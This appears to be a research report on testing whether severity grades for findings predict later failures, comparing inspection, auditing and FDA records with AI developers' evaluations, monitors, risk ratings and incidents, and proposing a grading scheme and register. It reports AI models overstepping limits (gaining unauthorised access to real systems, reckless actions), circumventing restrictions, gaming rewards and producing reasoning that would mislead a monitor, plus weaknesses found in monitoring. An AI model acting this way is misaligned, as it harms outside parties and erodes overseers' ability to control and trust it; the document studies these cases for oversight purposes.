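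Nursing homes do not hire their inspectors, so payment by the client cannot explain why inspectors underreport problems. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2009) surveyed 2,340 state inspectors and 50 directors of state inspection agencies about the causes. Among the inspectors, 46% blamed weaknesses in the inspection method, such as too many tasks. Nearly two thirds of the directors said inexperience led to underreporting at least sometimes. In the states that underreported most, 29% of inspectors said their initial training had not prepared them to grade problems properly, compared with 16% in the states that underreported least.

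In four states, more than 40% of inspectors also said that the process for settling disputes favoured nursing home operators over residents, and directors in seven states said that pressure from the industry or legislators may have compromised inspections. GAO regarded these as isolated cases, so lack of skill and time seems to have been a more common cause than pressure. The same may be true of auditors who never identify the controls they should have tested.

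CMS now monitors how often states lower or remove citations that nursing homes challenge, and expects them to do so in no more than 40% of cases. According to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2024 (FY24) State Performance Standards System (SPSS) Findings* (2025), 35 of 49 state agencies fully met a standard that combined this limit with one on unresolved disputes. An agency may lower a grade to correct a mistake rather than to concede to the home, but outsiders can investigate the reason only if the agency keeps both the original and the revised grade.

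The second inspectors also have to be independent of the first. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States' Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026), an audit by the US health department's inspector general, found that CMS checks state inspections using some of the same contractors that states hire to carry them out. Such a contractor could have a commercial reason not to find fault with the first inspection. Even an independent second inspection can show only that the first grade was too low by the inspectors' own standards. Researchers would still have to track what later happens to the residents to learn whether the grades predict harm.

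### Deaths filed under milder categories

A reader can spot a wrong grade from a written description, without a second inspection. When a medical device may have harmed someone, manufacturers, hospitals and others send a report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The person reporting chooses a category, such as death, injury or malfunction, and describes what happened. The FDA requires the death category whenever the device might have contributed to a patient's death or the cause of death is unknown.

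*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021) compared the reports' categories with their descriptions. The researchers used a language-processing program to search reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms such as "patient died" or "patient expired". It found 290,141 reports, 151,145 of them already in the death category. Because the search terms can appear in reports where nobody died, the researchers then read 1,000 of the others, chosen at random.

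They estimated that about 31,552 of the flagged reports outside the death category, or 23%, described a patient's death. Adding these to the 151,145 reports already filed as deaths gives about 182,700, so 17% of the deaths were filed in a milder category. *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, mistakenly gives the 23% as the share of all deaths.

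The FDA reads every report filed as a death but lacks the staff to read most of the others, so a death filed under another category may never reach a person who could notice the mistake. An AI developer would have the same problem if senior staff read only the findings that someone else had graded critical.

Some of the 17% may not have been errors. The FDA replied that a report can mention a death without belonging in the death category, and that doctors use many of the devices in very ill patients, who may die of their illness. The objection is reasonable because Lalani and colleagues counted reports in which the patient died but did not establish whether the device caused the death. But a reporter who is unsure of the cause must still choose the death category, so a patient's poor health alone does not justify a milder one.

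The search could also have missed deaths, because it finds a death only if the reporter mentioned it. It is more likely to find deaths that were miscategorized through carelessness than deaths that someone wanted to hide, since that person could leave the death out of the description as well as the category.

A report's description can also show that its grade is too high. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines FDA reports about devices that use AI, of which 91% were in the malfunction category and only two were in the death category. Both concerned the same blood glucose monitor, and according to each description, the death was unrelated to the device. Lalani and colleagues looked for misfiled reports only in the milder categories, so their method would not have found these two reports.

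## AI developers' records of early findings and later failures

Testing whether severity grades predict later failures requires records of what evaluations found before a release, how serious the developer thought it was, and what went wrong afterwards. AI developers keep most of these records but have published only parts of them. In the most careful published comparison, OpenAI forecast how often a model would misbehave and did not use severity grades. The evidence about grades comes mainly from companies that looked back after an incident and found that they had already seen something similar but milder.

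### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

Developers often test a new model with difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. A poor result shows that the model can go wrong, but not how often it will do so with ordinary users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a way to forecast how often. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying information, and had the new model rewrite the final reply. A separate language model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The rate of each kind in these replies, say 25 in every 100,000 for hateful content, was the forecast for the new model.

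After each release, the same checker read real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compared the two rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations that people had with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 shortly before its release and revised them in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

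Some of the results for GPT-5.4 are below, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist content | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six mistakes concerned extremist content, where the old and new models had both scored zero, so the prompts predicted neither a rise nor a fall. Among the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. The simulation was probably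 better, but by a smaller margin than the percentages suggest.

The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairings of a misbehaviour with a model. Much of that correlation arises because some misbehaviours are always common and others always rare. For the 27 pairings whose rates Williams and colleagues list, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.89 with the actual rates, compared with about 0.83 for the previous model's rates.

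Assuming that rates would not change therefore gives a fairly good forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer in 8. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected because their rates changed.

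OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The researchers attribute this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they expect to reduce.

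The same language model checked the simulated and the real replies, so it would overlook a subtle kind of misbehaviour in both, and the forecast would still look accurate. This weakness also affects severity grades. The simulation avoids another common problem, that models may behave better when they recognise a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with nearly all conversations from traditional tests.

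Outside researchers could use the method too, although less accurately. When Williams and colleagues started from a public collection of older conversations instead of OpenAI's private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Why frequency is not severity

These forecasts estimate how often misbehaviour happens, not how severe it is. The checker determines only whether a reply belongs in a category, so a mild insult and a vicious threat would each count once as harassment.

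The rule that the researchers used to score their forecasts also gives more weight to common misbehaviour. If *q* is the actual rate, *p* is the forecast and both are small, the penalty for a wrong forecast is approximately:

penalty = *q* × ln(*q* ÷ *p*) − (*q* − *p*)

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 1.7 for harassment and 3.5 for extremist content. Yet the scoring penalty for harassment was about three times as large, because harassment was 14 times as common. This scoring is sensible for forecasts of frequency, but someone who considers extremist content much more dangerous would want to weight it more heavily. EPSS, which forecasts attacks on software flaws, has the same limitation.

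The most serious failures may also be too rare to appear in a simulation. OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI still considers targeted tests better for rare but severe risks.

Severity grades also differ from the simulation in what they predict. The simulation uses calculator hacking before release to predict calculator hacking after it, whereas a critical grade means the grader thinks a small problem may lead to a larger and possibly different one. The two people who graded the log-deleting agent agreed that it deleted its log in 1.5% of trials but disagreed about what could follow, so a better estimate of that rate would not have settled their disagreement.

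### A top grade with no cases in it

OpenAI uses severity levels to monitor the AI agents that write software for its own staff. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that the monitoring system had checked tens of millions of coding sessions in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and OpenAI's safety and security staff reviewed them. Many came from red-teaming, in which employees deliberately try to provoke misbehaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues hidden aims of its own.

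If a company has never given a finding its top severity grade, that may be good news, but nobody can test whether the grade predicts serious failures. Its positive predictive value is undefined because there are no top-graded cases. Its sensitivity is zero if any serious failure has occurred and undefined if none has. The company's record could be the same whether it defined the grade well or badly.

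Finding no cases limits how common scheming could be only if the monitor can recognise it. If the monitor could recognise every case and found none in ten million sessions, the true rate would probably be below three in ten million, using the usual 95% standard. If it recognised only one case in ten, the limit would be 30 in ten million. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a stress test by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring.

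OpenAI had some evidence that its monitor worked, because the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. But employees are more likely to notice clumsy misbehaviour than a well-hidden scheme. Red-teaming is a better check because the testers know what they planted. However, it measures only whether the monitor recognises a planted case, not whether a real case of the same severity would lead to harm.

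The moderate grade is more promising to study because some alerts have received it. OpenAI could exclude the alerts its own staff provoked, then compare what happened after the remaining alerts with what happened after similar sessions without alerts. With at most about 1,000 alerts and probably few serious failures, OpenAI might need years of data.

### Failures that the evaluations missed

A severity grade can't predict a later failure if nobody recorded an earlier finding. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work on its own for very long periods. A limited group of staff was using it under supervision when it began to get around restrictions in ways the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a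 whole session instead of judging one action at a time.

These failures resemble control weaknesses that auditors miss because they never identify the right controls to test. Earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, so shorter tests gave little reason to expect the problem, and more honest or precise grading would not have helped.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be "low-severity". One missed case was a command that would have stopped every program the model could stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it ran.

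A low grade makes sense for that case if the machine held nothing important, but less sense if the grade was low because the command happened to fail, since the next one might not. The reason matters because OpenAI was grading gaps in safeguards it had just built, as part of deciding whether to restore access. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring access, which is encouraging, but that period is too short to test the low grades.

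Sometimes people notice a problem but have no grade to give it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. The following month, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its evaluations and user trials had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for flattery, and it released the update because of the good results.

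Testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well, so this one failure doesn't show that OpenAI should have trusted them. A company that held back every update its testers felt uneasy about might release very little. If OpenAI had asked its testers to record a grade and a reason for each update, it could have checked how often their unease came before a real problem. Without those records, OpenAI could easily let numbers outweigh the testers' unease, and it could learn only from the one case that went wrong.

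### "Milder forms" of the same behaviour

Anthropic's incidents in 2026 come closer to a test of grading, because the company had already published findings about the same kinds of behaviour. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to released models.

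In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that were examining new software, so the harm was much smaller than it could have been. One of the systems exposed its login details, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic attributed the incidents to two failings. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. Anthropic wrote that it had described "milder forms" of both in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It gave two examples:

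- Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing during a simulated business exercise, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.
- Claude Mythos Preview took reckless actions such as searching for users' login details.

Anthropic did not say what severity grade, if any, either finding had received at the time. The closest substitute is the overall risk rating it published for its models alongside similar findings. NDTV quotes a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had sent unauthorised emails in rare instances and had aggressively acquired login tokens during internal use. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". In an April risk update, Anthropic wrote that it had seen models willing to take misaligned actions (ones their developers did not intend) to complete difficult tasks. It called this willingness undesirable but did not believe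 it significantly raised the risk of very harmful actions.

Anthropic had therefore noticed the behaviour and judged it to matter little. Whether that was a grading error depends on which failure the grade was meant to predict. The ratings may have been right, because they concern catastrophic harm and the incidents caused none. But a rating of "very low" would have given little warning to someone who wanted to know whether a model might attack an outside company.

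Anthropic's finding about Mythos Preview could not have warned of the January 2026 incident with an early version of Opus 4.6, because Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview in February. Anthropic already had the incident in its records when it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 that month, but nobody discovered it until August. Accounting researchers face the same difficulty when an auditor grades a company during a fraud that nobody has yet uncovered.

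In an outside review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed with its assessment of "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. The undiscovered January incident does not contradict this, since it involved an early version of the model in a private test, but a lack of known incidents is reassuring only to the extent that someone has looked for them.

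Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident. Its second search covered 481 million, from which automated filters selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

### How the incidents themselves were graded

Anthropic changed its view of the incidents within six weeks. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. In September, after testing how the models reacted to altered evidence, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on those statements. In those tests, Mythos 5 usually continued even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

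The setting does not fully explain the behaviour either. In separate testing, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

A model's explanation can also mislead an automated grader. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Similarly, auditors in experiments graded a broken control as less severe after hearing a manager's explanation. Anthropic's other monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did catch the behaviour in the Mythos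 5 case.

Human reviewers also dismissed some warnings before the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks on the exercises the company uses to train models. Some exercises let a model earn a reward by cheating, which Anthropic believes can make the model more reckless. Reviewers sometimes mistook a flagged exercise for a false alarm, so it stayed in use longer than it should have. Anthropic suspects that gaps in this process contributed to the incidents but has not found a single root cause.

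The developer took other early signs seriously. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was trying to game its rewards. Discarding that training may have prevented a later failure. If so, the finding would look like a false alarm in any record that left out the fix.

Anthropic rated several aspects of each model's behaviour in the incidents separately instead of giving a single grade. It gave Mythos 5 the worst rating for ignoring strong evidence that its surroundings were real. Opus 4.7 got the best rating for accepting such evidence, but a middling one for not checking whether it had permission to attack. METR (2026) similarly rates incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and one for how deceptive it was. With separate scales, researchers can later learn which aspects predict serious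 failures, if any do.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models at least four times since 2025.

| Date | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Harm from misaligned actions | Very low, but higher than before |
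| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

The October rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and the February rating comes from the first full edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). According to Webull, when Anthropic raised the rating in August, it said it had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. It had said almost the same thing in April, when it kept the rating at "very low". By August it also knew of three of the four incidents. The higher rating therefore came after those failures, much as auditors often report a material weakness only after a restatement.

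That is a sensible way to update a risk assessment, but it makes the ratings hard to test as forecasts. "Very low" and "low" are words, not probabilities, and they refer to a catastrophe that may never happen. The description of the risk also changed from sabotage to misalignment more broadly, so part of the increase could reflect the new definition. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument into separate claims that outsiders can dispute one at a time, such as the claim that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. But only a defined later event could show whether the rating was too low.

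In October, METR published what it described as a relatively lightweight review of the August rating. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

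The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. If limited ability keeps the risk low, the rating could become wrong with the next model even if the safeguards stay the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk. A "low" rating is weak evidence if the methods would probably produce it whether the risk was low or high. For example, a reader might initially think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, that rating should lower the reader's estimate only to about 16%.

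According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards. In the original rating, Anthropic had assessed protection that was partly missing. Anyone testing Anthropic's forecasts should keep the original rating in the record, because people relied on it at the time.

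Anthropic also rated the risk from AI that automates research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models had become too capable for its most concrete tests. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. As in auditing, the two sides agreed overall but disagreed about a case near an important threshold. METR had much more private information for this review than for the one in October.

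METR set a useful precedent for recording such disagreements. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the February report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It published both reviews and described how they differed, so readers can see what changed between the developer's two versions.

### The mild findings that led to nothing

Anthropic's account begins with serious incidents and looks back to earlier findings that the company had considered mild, so it can't show that mild grades are dangerous. No developer seems to have published a count of the mild findings that were not followed by a serious incident, and without one we can't tell whether a mild finding was a warning or just a common event.

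Suppose a developer has published 100 mild findings and ten grave ones, and four serious incidents follow, all resembling mild findings. If the grades had no predictive value, this would happen about 68% of the time, because 91% of the findings were mild. If each grave finding were twice as likely as a mild one to lead to an incident, it would still happen about 48% of the time. This record is therefore compatible with both useless grades and moderately good ones.

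Anthropic's four incidents provide even less evidence than four independent cases would, because they all took place in evaluations that the same outside partner had built and all depended on the same kind of set-up mistake. A failing as broad as recklessness is also easy to match to some earlier finding. A price-fixing exercise and an attack on a real company have something in common, but few people would have predicted the second from the first. A fair test would need a rule, written before the incidents, for deciding which later failures count as the result of which findings.

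Anthropic may already have the data for a better comparison. It has searched 481 million transcripts for incidents of similar or greater severity. If it also counted the milder cases in those transcripts and recorded the model and date of each, it could check whether models that were often mildly reckless were more likely to do something serious later.

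## Designing a severity scheme whose grades can be tested

A developer that wants to know whether its severity grades predict serious failures has to decide what to record before the failures happen. Evidence from accounting, software security and health care supports a set of rules, although nobody seems to have tried the whole set on AI findings.

The scheme has four grades, and each comes with two forecasts for the following year, one for serious failures and one for recurrences. A serious failure is an incident that the recorded weakness contributed to and that rates level 3 or above on MIT FutureTech's scale, such as one that kills somebody or costs at least $1 million. A recurrence is milder and more common, and happens when the weakness appears again in real use or a tester gets around the repair.

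| Grade | Chance of a serious failure within a year | Chance of a recurrence within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 1% |
| Moderate | 0.5% | 5% |
| High | 2% | 15% |
| Critical | 5% | 30% |

These percentages are invented starting points. A developer would replace them as outcomes came in, but would judge each old grade by the percentages that applied when the grader gave it.

### What to record about each finding

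Graders should separately rate the harm done, the possible harm and the likelihood of a serious failure, so that readers can see which rating they disagree about. In software security, EPSS already forecasts attacks separately from the damage they would do. In this scheme, the two harm ratings use MIT FutureTech's five levels, and the grade depends only on the likelihood of a serious failure.

Likelihood is the hardest of the three to judge, and graders may not know whether a particular finding has a 2% or a 5% chance of leading to a failure. But writing "high" without a number is also a guess, and one that nobody can check. The scheme also gives a low grade to a tiny chance of a catastrophe, so any finding with possible harm at level 5 should go to senior managers whatever its grade.

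The grader also marks whether the weakness affects one safeguard or the whole organisation. Donelson and colleagues linked organisation-wide weaknesses to fraud already under way, but the raw rates of fraud revealed later were about the same for both kinds. An organisation-wide mark should therefore not raise the grade by itself until AI developers have evidence that it matters. The mark takes seconds to record, but giving it is awkward because it means criticising senior people. It is also easy to overuse, since almost any flaw can be blamed on management. Before marking a weakness as organisation-wide, the grader therefore has to name a second safeguard that the same cause would weaken.

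Minor findings that share a cause get a joint grade as well as their own. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, recommend borrowing this idea from the EU's rules for financial companies. Those rules also use thresholds that staff can check quickly, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses. Grouping takes time because somebody has to read all the minor findings. To avoid hindsight bias, graders should group findings only by causes they recorded before the failure. Researchers should count each group once when they test its joint grade.

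### Grading before seeing the developer's answer

The developer and an independent grader each grade the finding, and neither sees the other's grade until both have submitted. In experiments, auditors moved towards the grades managers had proposed, and the same may have happened at Magnum Hunter. The independent grader receives transcripts, system settings and plans for how customers will use the model, but not the developer's opinion of how serious the problem is.

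Adding a blind, independent grade roughly doubles the work of grading. It also leaves out some useful knowledge, because the developer's engineers understand the system better than an outsider and may know of another safeguard that makes the flaw harmless. The scheme lets them explain this after both grades are in. The independent grader may then change her grade, but the register keeps the first grade, the final grade and the reason for any change, so researchers can later check which grade was the better forecast. If discussion usually improves the grades, the developer's objection to blind grading was right.

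A developer could also withhold evidence in the hope of a lower grade. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that evaluators be free to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. In a severity scheme, "not enough evidence to grade" would be a separate entry, so nobody could count it as a low grade.

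Companies may be reluctant to keep superseded grades because a lawyer could later quote them in court. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites research suggesting that firms sometimes deliberately keep fewer records when they fear lawsuits. It also cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of litigation. Similar protection for initial grades would probably lead companies to grade more honestly, but it would also deprive some victims of evidence. A reasonable compromise is to protect the grade and its reasoning but not the underlying facts, such as transcripts and logs.

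### A confidential register of every grade

Every graded finding, including the low-grade ones, goes to a register outside the company. Accounting researchers could not test the middle grade because outsiders never saw it, and mild cases usually make up most of the data. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Each developer also files a yearly return with the number of evaluations it ran, even if it found nothing, so that researchers can tell whether a developer with no findings on the register had a safe year or just didn't report.

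The best precedent is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. But when the US railway regulator copied the system, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because developers compete more fiercely than airlines over the kind of information they would have to share.

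Submission should therefore be compulsory. But Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account. One answer is to divide these tasks between the register's staff and the regulator. The staff would have no power to punish a developer for a finding or its grade, and would tell the regulator only whether the developer had filed its returns. Serious incidents would still go to the regulator under existing laws.

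The duty to report also needs a precise trigger. When US rules on defect documents were unclear, carmakers withheld documents by denying that the problems concerned safety. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. For AI, the trigger could be any result that crosses a limit the developer wrote down before the test, or anything a staff member chooses to grade.

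Secrecy would limit the public to yearly totals for each grade, and even those could reveal too much. If only five companies build the most capable models, one unusual failure in an anonymous table may be enough to identify the company.

### Regrading a sample and penalising late reports

Each year, a second independent grader regrades a random sample of findings without seeing any earlier grade. Repeat inspections of nursing homes found serious problems that the first inspectors missed, and US auditors gave more adverse opinions after inspectors criticised their work on controls. Kalkar and colleagues would review a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that drew credible complaints. All three kinds are worth reviewing, but only the random cases can show how common undergrading is. If a tenth of all low grades were too low, regrading 150 of them would give an estimate of between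 about 5% and 15%.

Regrading takes specialists' time, and the second grader may be no better than the first. The developer could dismiss any difference as professional judgement, as auditors have done with inspectors' criticisms, and only later outcomes can show which grader was right.

The scheme should penalize late disclosure more than early disclosure. Companies that had warned investors of a weakness generally fared no better after restating their accounts than companies that had not, so a self-interested grader had little reason to report. A developer that registers a finding within 14 days pays no penalty for it. One that registers it later pays a fixed amount for each week of delay, whether or not a failure follows. The penalty is highest if a serious failure follows a finding that the developer knew about and never registered.

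Developers might register hundreds of vague findings to protect themselves, so early registration should protect a developer only for the weakness it described, and should never excuse leaving a known danger in place. A regulator also can't stop private lawsuits, which may cost developers much more than its fines, so legislators would have to address those. Connecticut's 2026 pilot for independent verification is a loose precedent, since a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

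### Who chooses and pays the grader

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers of the most capable models must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028 if their yearly revenue is more than $500 million. The California and New York laws only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

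The Illinois developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and must assess the developer's internal controls and disclose any conflicts of interest.

These rules don't solve the most familiar problem, which is that a company can still base next year's contract on this year's result, even if the auditor's fee doesn't depend on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, warns that auditors may expect future work or access to depend on favourable findings. Kalkar and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

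Limits on how much an auditor earns from one client are hard to apply when there are so few clients. In other fields, the usual limit is 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. A firm that audited only AI developers, all paying the same, would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%, and there may not be that many in the market. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

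There are two main alternatives to letting the developer choose and pay.

| | Developer hires | Pooled fund | Regulator assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the grader | The developer | The fund's administrator | A public body |
| Who pays | The developer | All developers, through a compulsory fee | Usually the developer |
| Main advantage | Can start at once | Strict graders don't lose clients | Developers can't shop for a lenient grader |
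| Main risk | The grader wants next year's contract | The administrator may favour cheap or familiar graders | Delays and weaker access to evidence |

Kalkar and colleagues favour the pooled fund. The administrator would pay graders when they reached agreed stages of the work, and would not pay them more for finding more problems. A developer could object to a grader who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. Part of the money would go into a reserve for retests and disputed findings, and neither the developers nor the original graders could block its use. The fund would need a new law, and several of the bodies that would run and supervise it do not exist yet.

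Having a regulator assign auditors is the older idea. Based on experience in accounting, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argued for either a central fund or a regulator that picks the auditor. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) agrees that public appointment reduces conflicts of interest, but warns of bureaucratic delays and notes that a private auditor may get less access than a public authority would. An appointed auditor could also still hope to sell the developer other services. In Britain, the financial regulator can order an expert review of a company at the company's expense, and either the regulator or the company may appoint the reviewer.

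The accounting evidence is stronger on the danger of letting a company choose its grader than on the danger of letting it pay the grader. Companies shopped for clean opinions by changing auditors, which they could not have done if someone else had assigned the auditors. Until a fund exists, a developer could therefore pay an outside body to draw a grader at random from a list of qualified firms and appoint that firm for three years. This would require no new law, but developers would have to be willing to give up the choice. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues object that developers still control the terms of such arrangements.

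Money should not be the main obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. Continuous audits could cost several million dollars a year, and the proposal requires someone other than the developer to pay for them.

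Individual graders need protection as well as their firms, because audit partners who gave adverse opinions ended up with less prestigious clients. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report, which makes one person answerable for it but also gives an unhappy client someone to blame. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, is a useful model because its members have contracts with a trust instead of with Meta, and separate trustees must agree before anyone can end a contract early. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest could shrink an already small pool of experts, many of whom hold shares in AI companies or used to work for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let recent employees do specific technical tasks but not lead an audit.

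The Illinois audits will not produce testable grades as the law stands. The auditor must describe material departures from the law's requirements but does not have to grade individual findings. The developer sends the state only a redacted copy of the report. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. Developers also do not have to report incidents below the law's "critical" category to the state. A short amendment could fix much of this by requiring a confidential annex with the first and final grade of every finding. The law already exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests and provides for anonymous yearly summaries from 2029, so a register could use the same arrangements.

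### The log-deleting agent, from discovery to register

Suppose the developer of the log-deleting agent adopts the scheme. On 1 March, its evaluators record that the agent deleted its log in 3 of 200 test runs. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%. The developer's safety team grades the finding moderate, because the behaviour is rare and engineers can block it by changing one permission.

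The independent grader doesn't see that grade. She rates the harm done at level 1 and the possible harm at level 4, because customers will let the agent handle payments and a missing log could hide a long series of wrong ones. For comparison, she looks at METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for AI developers that lists subverting a monitoring system among the unacceptable outcomes of sabotage by a model and recommends limiting agents' permissions. She rightly doesn't treat three clumsy deletions as evidence of deliberate sabotage. But she learns that nobody at the company reviews agents' permissions, and this lack of review could weaken the virus scanner as well as the log. She marks the weakness as organisation-wide and grades the finding critical.

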